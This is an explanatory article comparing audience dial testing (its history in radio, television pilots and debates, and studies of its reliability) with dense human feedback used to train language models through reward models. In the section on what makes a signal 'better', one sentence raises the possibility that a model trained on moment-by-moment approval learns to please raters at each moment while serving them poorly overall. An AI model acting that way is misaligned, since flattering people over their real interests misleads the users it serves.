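# Audience dial testing and dense human feedback for AI

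## What a dial test records, and what dense feedback means for AI

Dial testing is a method of audience research in which people turn a handheld knob up when they like what they are watching or hearing, and down when they dislike it. A computer reads every knob, usually once a second, so the researcher gets a running record of approval and not just a verdict at the end. The method dates from radio research of the late 1930s, and campaigns, advertisers and television studios still use it. Researchers also call it real-time response or continuous response measurement.

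Developers who train AI systems on human judgments have a similar choice. They can ask people to judge a whole answer or to rate parts of it, such as a sentence, a step of reasoning, or one turn of a conversation. Ratings of parts are called dense feedback, and they can show where an output went right or wrong. It is harder to say whether they make a better training signal, partly because people use both "dense" and "better" to mean several different things.

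### One session with the dials

*Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure step by step for researchers who study public messages about farming. The researcher seats a group, typically 25 people or fewer, in a room set up like a small theater and reads every group the same script. Everyone sets the dial to 50, which stands for indifference on a scale from 0 to 100. They practice on an unrelated video, turning the dial toward 100 if they agree with a statement such as "I trust the speaker" and toward 0 if they disagree. Then the real material plays. Lawson and colleagues put the ideal length at 30 seconds to three minutes, although pollsters use dials for entire presidential addresses. The software stores each person's dial number and position every second.

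A dial session produces many ratings, but participants can rate only one quality at a time. Lawson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which one of them, LaGrande, wanted to measure trustworthiness on a scale with five components: dependability, honesty, reliability, sincerity and trust. Asking one audience to watch the video five times would have spoiled the later ratings, so LaGrande showed it to five groups of 30 and had each group rate a single component.

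Researchers usually average all the dial readings at each second and plot the averages as a line. That line, or the line from one person's dial, is called a dial trace. Breazeale, who worked for a dial manufacturer, describes software that can draw separate lines for subgroups and lay the graph over the test video as it plays. The client can watch this version, or the moderator can replay it to the participants and ask about the high and low points.

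A questionnaire usually follows. Participants write their dial number on it so the researcher can match their answers to their traces. LaGrande's questionnaire showed that many viewers trusted an older man in the video because they associated him with their grandfather, which dial readings could not have shown. Some practitioners value this later stage most. Steve Hinkson, who ran dial groups for a political messaging firm, told The American Prospect in 2008 that collecting the dial data is typically not the most important part. The moderator uses the data to confront people with their own reactions and get them talking.

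Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, had 34 people in the Phoenix area turn dials during President Trump's State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. The lines for Democrats, Republicans and independents all rose above 60 when Trump honored a Coast Guard rescue swimmer (Cousens, Toufanian and Boudreau, *State Of The Union Special Report*, 2026). The dials fell below 30 during about 30 seconds on how Americans were tired of "winning". The pollsters warn against projecting such results onto the wider population. Fox News had a larger panel of 99 voters respond to the same speech (Hagstrom, *Dial shows how voters reacted to Trump criticizing Democrats*, 2026), but that is still small compared with an ordinary opinion poll.

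The questions asked before and after a speech may not yield a single verdict to compare with the trace. *State of the Union Dial Group* (Bennett, 2024) reported on 33 people who watched President Biden's address in March 2024. Their dials often reached 70 or more. The share with a favorable view of Biden rose from 21 percent before the speech to 58 percent after it, and 76 percent reacted positively to the address, but only 33 percent approved of his performance as president afterward. People made these last three judgments after seeing the whole speech, and which one the trace should match depends on what the researcher wants to know.

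It is also not always clear what a single reading means. As Papastefanou (2013) points out in *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device*, people have to notice a change in their own state and report it on a scale, and a finer scale seems to take more mental effort. The dial also stays where it was last set, and Papastefanou cites the researchers Maier and Faas, who worried that people forget to reset it. A reading of 70 at the ninetieth second might be a fresh judgment, or it might be left over from a line the speaker delivered twenty seconds earlier. The instructions can also leave room for interpretation. For CNN's debate broadcasts in 2008, the researcher Rita Kirk told participants to register "a favorable or unfavorable response" and let them decide what that meant. A viewer could turn the dial down because of a candidate, a policy or a tone of voice, and the trace would look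 the same.

### How language models learn from human judgments

The standard method for training a language model (a program that generates text) on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on problems, such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Lambert sees the particular role of preference training as teaching style and subtle preferences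 that are hard to quantify.

In the usual form of data collection, a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. This is a whole-output judgment, made after seeing everything. Collecting scores instead is harder to interpret because people differ a lot in how they use them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared choices and scores on judgments of aesthetic quality. When annotators scored items singly on a five-point scale, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10 percent for one annotator to 81 percent for another. When they chose between pairs, their rankings agreed better with the group's. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. These ranges overlap considerably, so the advantage of choices is modest. The comparison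 is relevant to dial tests because a dial position is also a score, and one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 55.

A choice has to become a number before a computer can train on it. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two rewards into a probability. If the reward model gives the first answer a reward of *a* and the second a reward of *b*, then

P(first preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

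where e is about 2.718. Take rewards of 1.0 and 0.0. Then e^1.0 is 2.718 and e^0.0 is 1, and 2.718 divided by 3.718 is 0.731, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first answer. Rewards of 6.0 and 5.0 give exactly the same 73 percent, because only the difference counts. Widen the gap to 2.0 and the chance goes up to 88 percent.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, if the person picked the first answer, the penalty is −log(0.731), or about 0.31. If the person picked the second, it is −log(0.269), or about 1.31, and the adjustment pushes the two rewards toward the opposite order. Over many thousands of pairs, the rewards settle into a scale that fits the choices as well as possible.

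*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the formula as a local approximation, so using it doesn't require believing that human values are a single number. The reward represents whatever the raters based their judgments on for the answers they saw. Its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, and its scores for answers unlike any in the data are extrapolations.

The choice does not show where the better answer was better. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an answer about boiling water. The answer's first sentence states, wrongly, that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, and the next states, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature there. An ordinary reward model gives the two sentences a single score, −0.35 in the illustration, which developers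 attach to the last word or word fragment. The training process then has to determine which parts of the answer caused the low score, a problem known as credit assignment. In the dense version, the false sentence gets −0.5 for accuracy and the true one gets +0.5, and each gets +0.3 for relevance.

A reward model can score every word without dense feedback from people. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train by taking one label for the whole solution, right or wrong, and copying it onto every word. The resulting model gives a running estimate of whether the solution will be correct, which looks a lot like a dial trace even though no person judged the individual parts.

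### Three things that "dense" runs together

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. Three distinctions matter most for comparing dials with the feedback that AI developers collect: how small a piece people rate, whether they rate it during or after the experience, and whether they give a reason.

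A segment is the piece that gets one rating. On a dial it is a second of video, regardless of where a thought begins or ends. Text offers more natural units, though people don't always agree on them. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark errors in answers and found little agreement on exactly where an error started and stopped. The annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error, and on whether a given part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so the researchers used sentences as segments for the first kind of error and parts of sentences for the second. For missing information they kept one rating for the whole answer, because an omission isn't located in any particular sentence.

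Someone using a dial rates the opening of a speech before hearing the end, so they cannot tell whether a slow passage is setting something up. An annotator with a finished text can read on, go back and revise their ratings. The rating task itself may change the experience. Kirk's participants said they paid more attention because they were focusing on the words.

Ratings also differ in how much they explain. A falling dial shows that people disliked something at about that moment. In span annotation, people mark passages of a finished text as good or bad, often with a reason, so an annotator who labels a sentence "unverifiable" also identifies the fault. Process supervision trains a model on judgments of each reasoning step instead of the final answer alone, and its labels usually explain less. Lambert gives the typical labels as −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct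 one, and notes that a correct step need not be on the path to a solution.

| Form of feedback | Segment | When the person rates | What the rating carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial rating | Usually one second | During the experience | A number |
| Span annotation | A phrase or sentence | Afterward, on a finished text | Good or bad, often with a reason |
| Process supervision | One reasoning step | Afterward, on written-out steps | A label such as −1, 0 or 1 |
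| Thumbs-up on one turn | One reply in a conversation | After the reply, often with the conversation still going | Up or down |

Only the dial is dense in the sense of being immediate, and only span annotation regularly includes a reason, so a finding about one kind of feedback in the table may not hold for another. Even if a reaction delay of a few seconds makes dial traces less reliable, that is no reason to avoid asking a mathematician to check a proof line by line. Likewise, success with proof checking would be weak evidence for training a chatbot on second-by-second approval, because the correctness of a proof step doesn't depend on how the reader feels about it.

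Users also choose whether to give a thumbs-up. Metz and colleagues suggest that someone who bothers to click probably had a very good or very bad reaction, so developers should not read the clicks as they would read answers to a direct question. Most replies get no click, which could mean that the user was content, was indifferent or had closed the browser tab.

### What a "better" signal could mean

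One meaning is that the signal agrees more closely with considered judgment, which is what people conclude when they have seen everything and had time to think. Moment-by-moment ratings can differ greatly from that judgment. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, quotes the researcher John Baggaley, who had to stop a television producer from firing a presenter whose appearances coincided with drops in the audience's ratings. The ratings were for visual appeal, but the program was educational. Baggaley added that a program can score high from moment to moment and still fail at its main purpose. However, if the standard is the verdict people give at the end, dense feedback can at best match it, and collecting the verdict directly will often be simpler. Dense feedback can beat the final verdict only when measured against an outside check, such as whether the facts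 are right, or against a more careful judgment than raters normally have time for.

A signal could also be better because it trains a better model, but agreement with raters doesn't guarantee that. Individual sentence scores might be noisier than whole-answer verdicts and still help, because they show which parts of an answer to change. But ratings that people give sincerely and consistently could also train a model to please them at every moment and serve them poorly overall. To find out which kind of feedback trains a better model, developers need to train comparable models on each and compare the results.

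A signal is also an improvement if it does either job equally well in less human time. Published figures vary widely on how much time it takes to collect reasons as well as judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators averaged just under a minute per judgment, then took roughly five times as long to talk through their reasons afterward. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds for simply choosing between them. The prompts in that study were deliberately hard and the answers long, so reading probably took up most of the time in both tasks. Recording reasons seems to add little time when people do it during careful reading that they have to do anyway, but much more when it is a separate task.

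Speed comparisons also depend on the unit counted. The span study reports that its method is more than nine times faster per training pair, because each disliked passage yields an extra pair once a language model has rewritten it. No person has compared the two versions in those extra pairs. Wu and colleagues report about six minutes per question for both of their annotation tasks, but in that time an annotator either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers with one another, which makes six pairs.

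## Case histories from radio, television and televised debates

For most of its history, dial testing has helped producers decide which parts of a program to change and network executives decide whether to air it. A second-by-second record shows producers where the problems are, but executives could decide from a total score alone. Accounts of audience testing often fail to distinguish these decisions, and some of the best-known stories do not involve dials.

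### The Program Analyzer

The first version of the instrument used buttons. According to Time's *What Do They Like?*, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton, a researcher at CBS, started work on it soon after they teamed up in 1937. They called it the Program Analyzer or, informally, "Little Annie". A listener held a green button in one hand and a red one in the other, pressing green for as long as they liked what they were hearing, red for as long as they disliked it, and neither if they were indifferent. Each press moved a pen on a strip of paper that could record ten listeners.

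Tore Hallonquist and Edward Suchman described the early results in a chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944). In one example, a radio announcer introduced a famous war veteran. Twenty listeners were pressing green as the announcer began. Nine seconds later only ten were, and the number stayed near ten until the announcer gave the veteran's name, when it jumped to 22. The researchers advised saying the name sooner. A questionnaire at the end would probably have missed this, because listeners remembered only a few parts of a program and gave too much weight to the ending.

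After the broadcast, an interviewer put the strip of paper on the wall and asked people why they had pressed when they did. Some denied having pressed red, to avoid admitting a minority opinion. Others couldn't remember, so the interviewer replayed the passage. Listeners could point out faults in the program, but asking them how to improve it was generally unproductive, so the writers had to work out the fixes themselves.

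The profiles could also show disagreement that an average would have hidden. Fifty-nine people heard a drama about civilians fighting in occupied Yugoslavia, and 16 of them had close relatives in the armed forces. When the narrator described an army of clerks, plumbers and dentists, approval rose sharply among these 16 and only moderately among the other listeners. Sixteen is a small sample, but the difference mattered for planning because more and more families would soon have someone in the armed forces.

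Hallonquist and Suchman also describe a series on the war whose producers followed the advice from testing. The series opened with a proclamation in German, and half the listeners said they would have turned it off. That opening scored −0.40 on a scale from −3.19, for unbroken dislike, to +3.19. The next broadcast tested had an English opening and scored +0.57. A third, with a shorter announcement after the "V for Victory" theme from Beethoven, scored +0.95. The broadcasts differed in more than their openings, and elsewhere the chapter gives the changes in a different order. Dropping the German was probably good advice, but asking listeners one question after the broadcast might have led to the same advice.

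A serial that mixed rural gossip, homely philosophy and old songs averaged 0.48 in each of its first two tests. Everybody liked the old-time songs, but only religious listeners enjoyed the hymns, and other listeners strongly objected to them. After the producers cut the number of hymns to two, a later episode averaged 0.66. The show's ordinary audience rating eventually more than doubled, but by then the producers had also made the characters younger, and there was no similar, unchanged serial to compare it with.

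The meaning of a button press was not always clear. Listeners to a melodrama might press red at the villain while absorbed in the story, and Hallonquist and Suchman suspected that the harder they pressed, the less they wanted to switch off. A producer who cut every disliked moment would have cut the suspense. The researchers also told one group to judge whether they liked each part and another to judge whether it interested them, and the two groups produced nearly the same profiles. Listeners seemed to judge music by whether they liked it, news by whether it interested them, and discussions by whether they agreed.

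*Radio Reception and Theories of Society*, a seminar paper by Schmidt (2006), describes how the device was used outside the university. Stanton used it at CBS, and the advertising agency McCann-Erickson paid a royalty for it from 1943. Researchers who tried a similar device in classrooms tested pairs of labels such as "understand" and "don't understand", or "important" and "unimportant", but the only pair that gave consistent results was "I am getting what I want" and "I am not getting what I want". Schmidt concludes that the signal suited broadcasters much better than teachers. That seems right, since broadcasters mostly want to give listeners what they want, while teachers often have to cover material students would rather skip.

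### Knobs, theaters and casting decisions

By the late 1940s NBC was showing filmed copies of its television programs to audiences in an RCA theater two or three times a week. Beville, then NBC's research director, explains in *Viewers Rate Television Programs* that up to 80 people at a time turned a knob to "Good", "Fair" or "Poor". The network wanted to know, for example, how long a scene could last before people tired of it. Horace Schwerin, whose company supplied the knobs, also tested people at home. Numbers flashed on their screens at intervals, and viewers marked their reactions at each number on a paper ballot. Schwerin told Broadcasting (1949) that the home and studio scores agreed very closely, though he sold studio tests and so stood to gain from that result.

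By 1966, networks were making large changes based on such tests. Time's *Panic Buttons* reported that CBS had dropped the actress Chris Noel from the comedy *Pistols and Petticoats* because the line tracking the audience's response plunged whenever she appeared. The network also cut a subplot and replaced ten other performers in its planned series. ABC's producers rewrote *That Girl* to give more attention to the heroine's acting career, and gave her a different boyfriend.

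The trace in Noel's case showed that people's ratings fell during her scenes, but not whether she was the reason. Her lines, the character or the way the scenes were shot might have caused the drop. CBS apparently assumed that whoever was on screen was at fault. One-second ratings don't solve this credit assignment problem, because everything in a scene gets the same rating.

### CBS Television City

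CBS opened a permanent research center, Television City, in the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas in 2001. The site appealed to CBS because the tourists there came from all over the country and had time to spare. TVWeek's *New CBS research site is no gamble* (2001) described viewers holding a red button in one hand and a green one in the other, much like Lazarsfeld's listeners. CBS preferred buttons because they produced spikes, which are easier to define than the curves from a dial. By 2015, when NextTV published *Inside TV's Secret Lab*, the center had switched to dials and added a "tune-out" button for viewers who would have changed the channel.

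Recruiters brought in about two dozen tourists at a time and told them that their votes would count. The goal was 225 viewers for each pilot (the trial episode a network orders before committing to a series) at each stage of testing, or nine or ten sessions. Viewers turned their dials during the show and answered questions. Staff then used the results to choose people for focus groups, avoiding groups with too many admirers or too many critics. In 2001 executives in New York and Los Angeles could already follow the responses live and change the questions during a session.

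According to TVWeek, the results could affect which pilots CBS picked up, where it scheduled them, who starred in them and even which jokes stayed in. David Poltrack, the CBS research chief who conceived the center, told NextTV that a network with a hit pilot has to make 21 more episodes, so it needs to understand what people liked about the first one.

CBS also ran tests in Orlando, where Poltrack found that audiences gave higher scores than audiences in Las Vegas. A pilot's score therefore means little without comparison to the scores of other pilots tested in the same city.

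Describing the center's accuracy in 2001, Poltrack said that in 20 years no show had drawn a larger share of the audience than his team had estimated, and that the estimates had been too high about 10 percent of the time. Best guesses should miss in both directions, so these estimates look more like upper limits. The record also covers only shows that CBS broadcast, and most of it predates Television City. We don't know how much the buttons contributed, because Poltrack's team also used telephone surveys and other tests.

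CBS guarded its methods closely, and Poltrack declined to name any hits that Television City had helped. The edits NextTV could report came from CBS's competitors. NBC's research chief, Alan Wurtzel, described how the makers of *Scrubs* recut the pilot to give bigger roles to supporting characters whom test audiences liked. At FX, viewers of the *Justified* pilot objected when the character Boyd Crowder was shot dead. The producers let him live, and he became one of the show's main characters.

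Both changes look sensible, but it isn't clear that a dial prompted either of them. In 2005, NBC mainly tested pilots by showing them to about 400 people over cable television and telephoning the viewers afterward, according to TVWeek's *It's Time to Put Pilots to the Test* (2005). ABC did much the same after trying rough cuts on focus groups. Cable tests have no moment-by-moment record. People can easily say after a program which characters they liked, and they are unlikely to forget that a favorite died.

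Brooks, who ran research at the USA Network, advised testers in *Uses and Misuses of Program Research* (1991) to look at the pieces of a program before the whole, meaning its characters, story, setting and pace. He called knobs and buttons "fun" and thought they could shed some light on strong and weak moments, so long as someone asked viewers why they felt that way. In his experience, the best predictor of a continuing series' success was the appeal of its characters. Viewers can rate a character directly, so researchers don't have to reconstruct that rating from the many scattered seconds of a trace in which the character appears.

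### Two hits that tested badly

*Seinfeld* is the standard example of mistaken audience research. In 1989 NBC tested the pilot without dials, by showing it to households over unused cable channels and then telephoning them. Battaglio, in *The Research Memo That Almost Killed Seinfeld*, quotes the network's internal memo, which rated the pilot "weak". Most NBC pilots got that rating, but an executive remembered this one as "a weak weak".

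Wurtzel calls the story an "urban myth", arguing that the pilot had almost nothing to do with the show that aired. He has a point, since viewers complained about the supporting characters and the pilot did not yet have Elaine, one of the series' four leads. Warren Littlefield, the NBC executive who championed the show, recalls in TVWeek's *How 'Seinfeld' broke the mold* (2001) that the network's one creative request was to add a woman. The show also did not become a top-five hit until 1993, so the test audience's reaction may have been a fair guide to how viewers would first respond.

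Even so, the detailed reactions would have been a poor guide to editing the show. Viewers liked Jerry Seinfeld's stand-up routines and disliked the scenes in which he and his friends did ordinary things. One said that you can't get too excited about going to the laundromat. A producer who followed these reactions would have kept the stand-up and cut the scenes that became central to the series. Littlefield's explanation is that research favors the familiar and works better once a show has aired several episodes. If he is right, second-by-second ratings from the same viewers would not have helped, because those viewers had not yet learned to enjoy the show.

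*All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted father that CBS first broadcast in 1971, is a better case for judging dials. Lear, its creator, described in a memoir how he watched a CBS test group through one-way glass. People howled with laughter while turning their dials to the left, toward dislike. He thought they were embarrassed to approve of ethnic slurs in front of strangers. Two large gauges above the television set registered the group's reaction, so people may also have been able to see how everyone else was voting.

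The instructions may have been part of the trouble. According to Lear, the host told people to turn the dial to the right if they found something funny and to the left if it offended them. Many of the jokes did both, so a viewer who was amused and offended at once had no correct setting, and a single line on a graph would have shown only the offense.

None of these accounts of *All in the Family* gives a test score, and they differ on which test the show failed. EBSCO's *All in the Family Confronts Controversial Issues* says an ABC test audience responded so poorly that the network declined the series. In Schaefer's *An Unaired All In The Family Episode Cost ABC $250K*, Lear says that ABC's studio audience roared and the executives were simply afraid. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Before TV shows air, they have to survive ... The Lab*, the head of the testing company ASI says that the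 show "bombed in testing", but that the producers then used some of the advice and made the central marriage warmer. If he is right, the test was a poor predictor of the show's success but produced some useful advice.

### The pilots that nobody broadcast

Wurtzel told NextTV that a pilot below a certain score will not work, but that a high score does not predict a hit, because nobody knows how good the next episodes will be or when the network will schedule them. Networks can check the claim about high scores fairly easily, because they broadcast those pilots and see some of them fail. But if a low-scoring pilot never airs, there are no audience figures to compare with its score.

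Preston Beckman, who ran ratings research at NBC in the *Seinfeld* years, told Battaglio that it wasn't unusual for low-scoring pilots to get on the air, but that it was very rare for one to become a big hit. This supports Wurtzel's rule. But networks did not pick these pilots at random. Each presumably had a supporter at the network, as *Seinfeld* did when an executive gave up a Bob Hope special to pay for four more episodes. That should have made the pilots that aired better than the ones left behind. On the other hand, a network that expects a show to fail because of a low score may give it a small order or a bad time slot, which makes it more likely to fail.

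Brooks cites the best summary figures, which come from a study at one network. Pilots that tested strongly were more than twice as likely to succeed as moderate ones, and moderate ones did better than weak ones. This fits with Wurtzel's caution about hits, because if one moderate pilot in five succeeded, strong pilots would succeed a little more than two times in five, and most would still fail. The study used the network's whole testing procedure, so it doesn't separate the effect of dials or buttons, if the network used them, from the effect of the questions.

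Vendors have claimed much more. ASI's predecessor, Audience Surveys, told Time that its system was 92 percent accurate, meaning that it weeded out all but 8 percent of the shows that would have been unpopular. If 25 of every 100 pilots would succeed on the air, about the success rate Brooks gives for network television, the test has to reject 69 of the 75 failures to meet that claim. It could also reject 23 of the 25 successes and still meet it, but a network that rejected 92 pilots at random would do just as well on average. The figure is also hard to believe because nobody has observed whether the shows the test weeded out would have been unpopular.

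A demonstration that ASI gave to television critics in 2006 had the same weakness. The company screened a pilot about undercover volleyball players, and within two minutes more than two-thirds of the women had pressed a button to indicate that they would change the channel. ASI's chief called it one of the worst scores he had seen. The network UPN had never broadcast the show, so the score could not be checked against the response of a broadcast audience.

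A test's accuracy is also hard to judge when producers change the show after testing. Brooks gives the example of *Hill Street Blues*, an influential police drama that supposedly failed its test. Viewers said they wouldn't watch it, but they liked several characters, and the producers made significant changes before the premiere. The broadcast version became a hit, but it is hard to say whether the test was wrong about the pilot or the changes worked. If producers act on every bad result, a useful test can look inaccurate because the failures it predicts never happen.

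Brooks thinks most stories about shows that tested badly and became hits are distorted or false. Producers like to tell them, just as research companies like to tell stories about successful edits, and neither group has much reason to mention the hundreds of unremarkable cases. The overall success rate of new shows does not settle the argument either. In 1991 Brooks put it at about 25 percent. Of the 48 shows the networks announced for 2013–14, 15 (31 percent) came back for another season, and the following year's figure was closer to half. But Sternberg (2025) points out in *A Brief History of Predicting TV Hits and Misses* that the benchmark for a successful series has gradually fallen over some 40 years. This may be why more shows are surviving.

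### From message testing to the live line

Political consultants use dials much as producers do, to test which words audiences like before a candidate says them in public. The best-known practitioner is Frank Luntz, who also convenes groups of voters to watch debates and then explains their reactions on television. In advertising quoted by Mitchell, his company offers to show clients people's opinions moving across the screen over the client's own words, and says that the technique "guarantees perfection". Mitchell found much more modest claims in the research literature.

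On June 3, 2007, CNN's online broadcast of a Democratic primary debate in New Hampshire showed viewers a graph of a test audience's reactions beneath the candidates. Rita Kirk and Dan Schill, two communication professors at Southern Methodist University, had helped persuade the network to try it. CNN used the graph more widely in the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. American consultants marketed the system abroad, and broadcasters in Australia, New Zealand and Britain adopted it for their own debates.

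Mitchell quotes a 2008 report that CNN thought the dials had raised its debate ratings, including an audience of 9.2 million for the second presidential debate that year. Higher ratings are a good commercial reason to show the on-screen graph, or "worm", whether or not it is accurate. Kirk and Schill defended the method by citing 11 studies of its reliability and validity. Mitchell notes that all of them tested dials in controlled settings, and none tested a graph that viewers at home could see while making up their own minds. The studies therefore leave open the separate question of whether the worm influences those viewers.

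Pollsters and broadcasters still collect dial traces, as the State of the Union panels of 2024 and 2026 show. But the traces are even harder to check for political speeches than for television pilots, where they can at least be compared with whether the series is renewed or canceled. A consultant who cuts a line from a speech because the dial ratings dipped will never find out how voters would have reacted to it, and an election result doesn't show how much each remaining line helped or hurt.

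## Measurement studies of dial traces

Researchers can rarely check a dial trace against what happened afterward, so they usually measure the same reactions again with another device, another panel or a questionnaire, and compare the results. Much of this work comes from German researchers who study televised debates. Computer scientists have also contributed, because they need people to label the emotions in recordings moment by moment to train software to recognize them. Both groups have found better evidence that traces measure a rater's overall leaning than that they measure the timing and size of reactions to particular moments. This is a problem for dense feedback, which is collected to learn about those moments.

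### Dials that stay put and buttons that reset

Researchers call a dial "latched" because it stays where the viewer last left it. A push button resets, so it records something only when the viewer presses it. Maier (2013) explains the consequences in *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages*. Dials give a number for every second, but each reading depends partly on the one before, and a viewer whose dial is not moving may still be reacting. Buttons show when a viewer felt strongly enough to act. With four buttons, a viewer can also praise or fault two debaters separately, while someone with a dial has to combine these impressions into one number. But a simple button cannot record how strong the reaction was.

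If a viewer likes one line and then feels nothing in particular for half a minute, the dial may stay high the whole time, while the button records one press.

The best-known comparison of dials and buttons correlated reactions to the second debate of the 2002 German election, recorded with dials in one study and with buttons in another. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. According to Maier, the correlation was 0.39 over the whole debate and at most 0.69 at key moments. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one series that the other could predict, here 15 percent over the whole debate and at most 48 percent at key moments.

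Maier takes these figures as a sign that both devices are reliable. Papastefanou disagrees, because researchers normally consider even a reliability coefficient of about 0.60 low to moderate. This comparison can't easily settle the argument, because the devices, instructions and participants all differed. Latching alone would make the series diverge in quiet stretches, so the low overall figure doesn't show that people turned their dials at random. The series probably agreed better at key moments because many people reacted at once. But 0.69 is the highest result from several passages, so it makes the agreement look better than it usually was. A speechwriter with only one of these traces could not assume that the other device would have shown the same dips.

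### Repeating the measurement

Early studies of the Program Analyzer reported very high reliability, and Papastefanou's review lists correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 from studies that compared one half of their data with the other. Correlations were much lower when people rated the same material twice. Boyd and Hughes repeated their measurements after a week and found an average correlation of 0.53, which they called low. People who watch something again already know what is coming, so some of the difference between their ratings may reflect a real change in their reactions, although Papastefanou points out that any repeated questionnaire has a similar problem.

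Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, tested whether real-time response (RTR) measurement works outside the laboratory. Viewers of three German state election debates rated the candidates on their own phones or computers, using buttons ranging from "++" to "−−". For each debate, the researchers randomly split the audience in half 1,000 times, each time correlating the two halves' average traces after smoothing them over five seconds. The average correlation was 0.67 in Schleswig-Holstein, 0.70 in North Rhine-Westphalia and 0.30 in Lower Saxony. The researchers had set 0.6 as the minimum for acceptable reliability and concluded that the traces did not consistently meet it.

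A full panel's average is more reliable than that of half the panel. If *r* is the correlation between the halves, the usual estimate of the full panel's reliability is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), or about 0.80, 0.82 and 0.46 for the three debates. The last figure is still poor for a panel of 173 people. Viewers in Lower Saxony pressed a button only once every 38 seconds on average, compared with every 16 and 10 seconds in the other states. They also had to rate the moderators, which may have made the task harder.

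The phones may not be the main problem. Waldvogel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which randomly assigned groups used either an on-screen slider or a physical dial, and the two traces correlated at 0.77. In another study, one group used physical devices in a laboratory and another used an app at home, and the correlations were above 0.51. This comparison was less controlled because the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. *Assessing the Impact of Political Involvement on the Reliability and Validity*, a much larger field study with 5,660 participants during the 2017 German federal campaign, found that data quality varied with political involvement but remained within accepted standards.

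Both of these field studies counted a second without a press as a neutral rating, but a viewer at home who isn't pressing anything might be unimpressed, absorbed in the debate, or out of the room.

Researchers often also report Cronbach's alpha, which usually looks much better. They treat each minute or speaking turn as a questionnaire item and check whether people who gave a candidate many good ratings in one also did so in the others. Waldvogel and colleagues found alphas between 0.90 and 0.96. Papastefanou gave small groups of viewers a two-button keypad to use at home and found values from 0.68 to 0.99.

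These figures are less impressive than they look. Alpha rises with the number of items, and with 42 speaking turns, an average correlation between turns of only 0.087 produces an alpha of 0.8. More importantly, alpha will be high if a candidate's supporters press green throughout. As Waldvogel and colleagues acknowledge, high consistency could mean that people are hardly responding to changes in what they are watching. That would make the ratings useless for identifying which sentence worked.

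### How much a panel of 30 can show

Even with a perfect device, a small panel gives an imprecise average. Suppose 30 viewers rate independently of one another, and their dial positions at a given second have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a measure of how far they spread around the average. The standard error, or typical error in the panel's average, is

20 / √30 ≈ 3.7 points

If a panel of 34 people averages 60, the average in the population it represents could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 67. A two-point change in the panel's average is too small to interpret, because a single viewer who turns the dial by 60 points can cause it. Lines for subgroups are less precise. If the panel divides evenly into Democrats, Republicans and independents, each line has a standard error of about 6 points. Halving the error takes four times as many people.

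Researchers can often measure a change more precisely than a level, because the same people are on the panel at both moments. This requires each person's own change, which the average line on a screen doesn't show. Researchers also have to correct for how many moments they checked. An hour-long trace has 3,600 readings, and searching them for dips will turn up some that are due to chance. The calculation assumes that raters are independent, so if viewers influence one another, the true error is larger than the calculated one.

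The browser studies give a rough idea of how similar two whole traces from small panels would be. If two panels produce traces that correlate at *r*, and the researcher changes the size of each panel by a factor of *k*, the expected correlation is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the North Rhine-Westphalia debate, the most reliable of the three, two halves of 131 people each correlated at 0.70. With 30 people in each half, *k* is about 0.23 and the expected correlation is about 0.35. Thirty people with dials might do better, because a dial records a reading from every person every second. Still, 0.35 is poor, and many commercial dial groups have about 30 people.

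### Party loyalty and later verdicts

Reliable ratings could still measure the wrong thing. Debate researchers usually test validity by checking whether the ratings fit what else they know about the viewers. Maier reports that partisans rate their own candidate significantly higher, with both dials and buttons. Waldvogel and colleagues used button presses to tell supporters of the two main parties apart with 79 to 89 percent accuracy. The highest figure comes from a group in which 78 percent supported the same party, so guessing that party for everyone would have been right 78 percent of the time.

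These results show that people aren't pressing at random. But a viewer who pressed green at every sentence from a favorite candidate would also pass the test, and their trace would contain no information about any particular sentence.

Ratings also match later verdicts on who did well. In the three state debates, viewers' average ratings of a candidate strongly predicted how they judged the candidate's performance afterward, even after the researchers controlled for party loyalty. The standardized coefficients were between 0.79 and 0.89, on a scale that usually runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a very strong one. In Papastefanou's home studies, each additional green press for a candidate raised the odds that the viewer would name that candidate the winner by about 8 percent, so ten additional presses roughly doubled the odds. Red presses made no detectable difference. The ratings predicted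 the verdict very well in one of the two studies of the 2002 debate but had no significant effect on it in the other.

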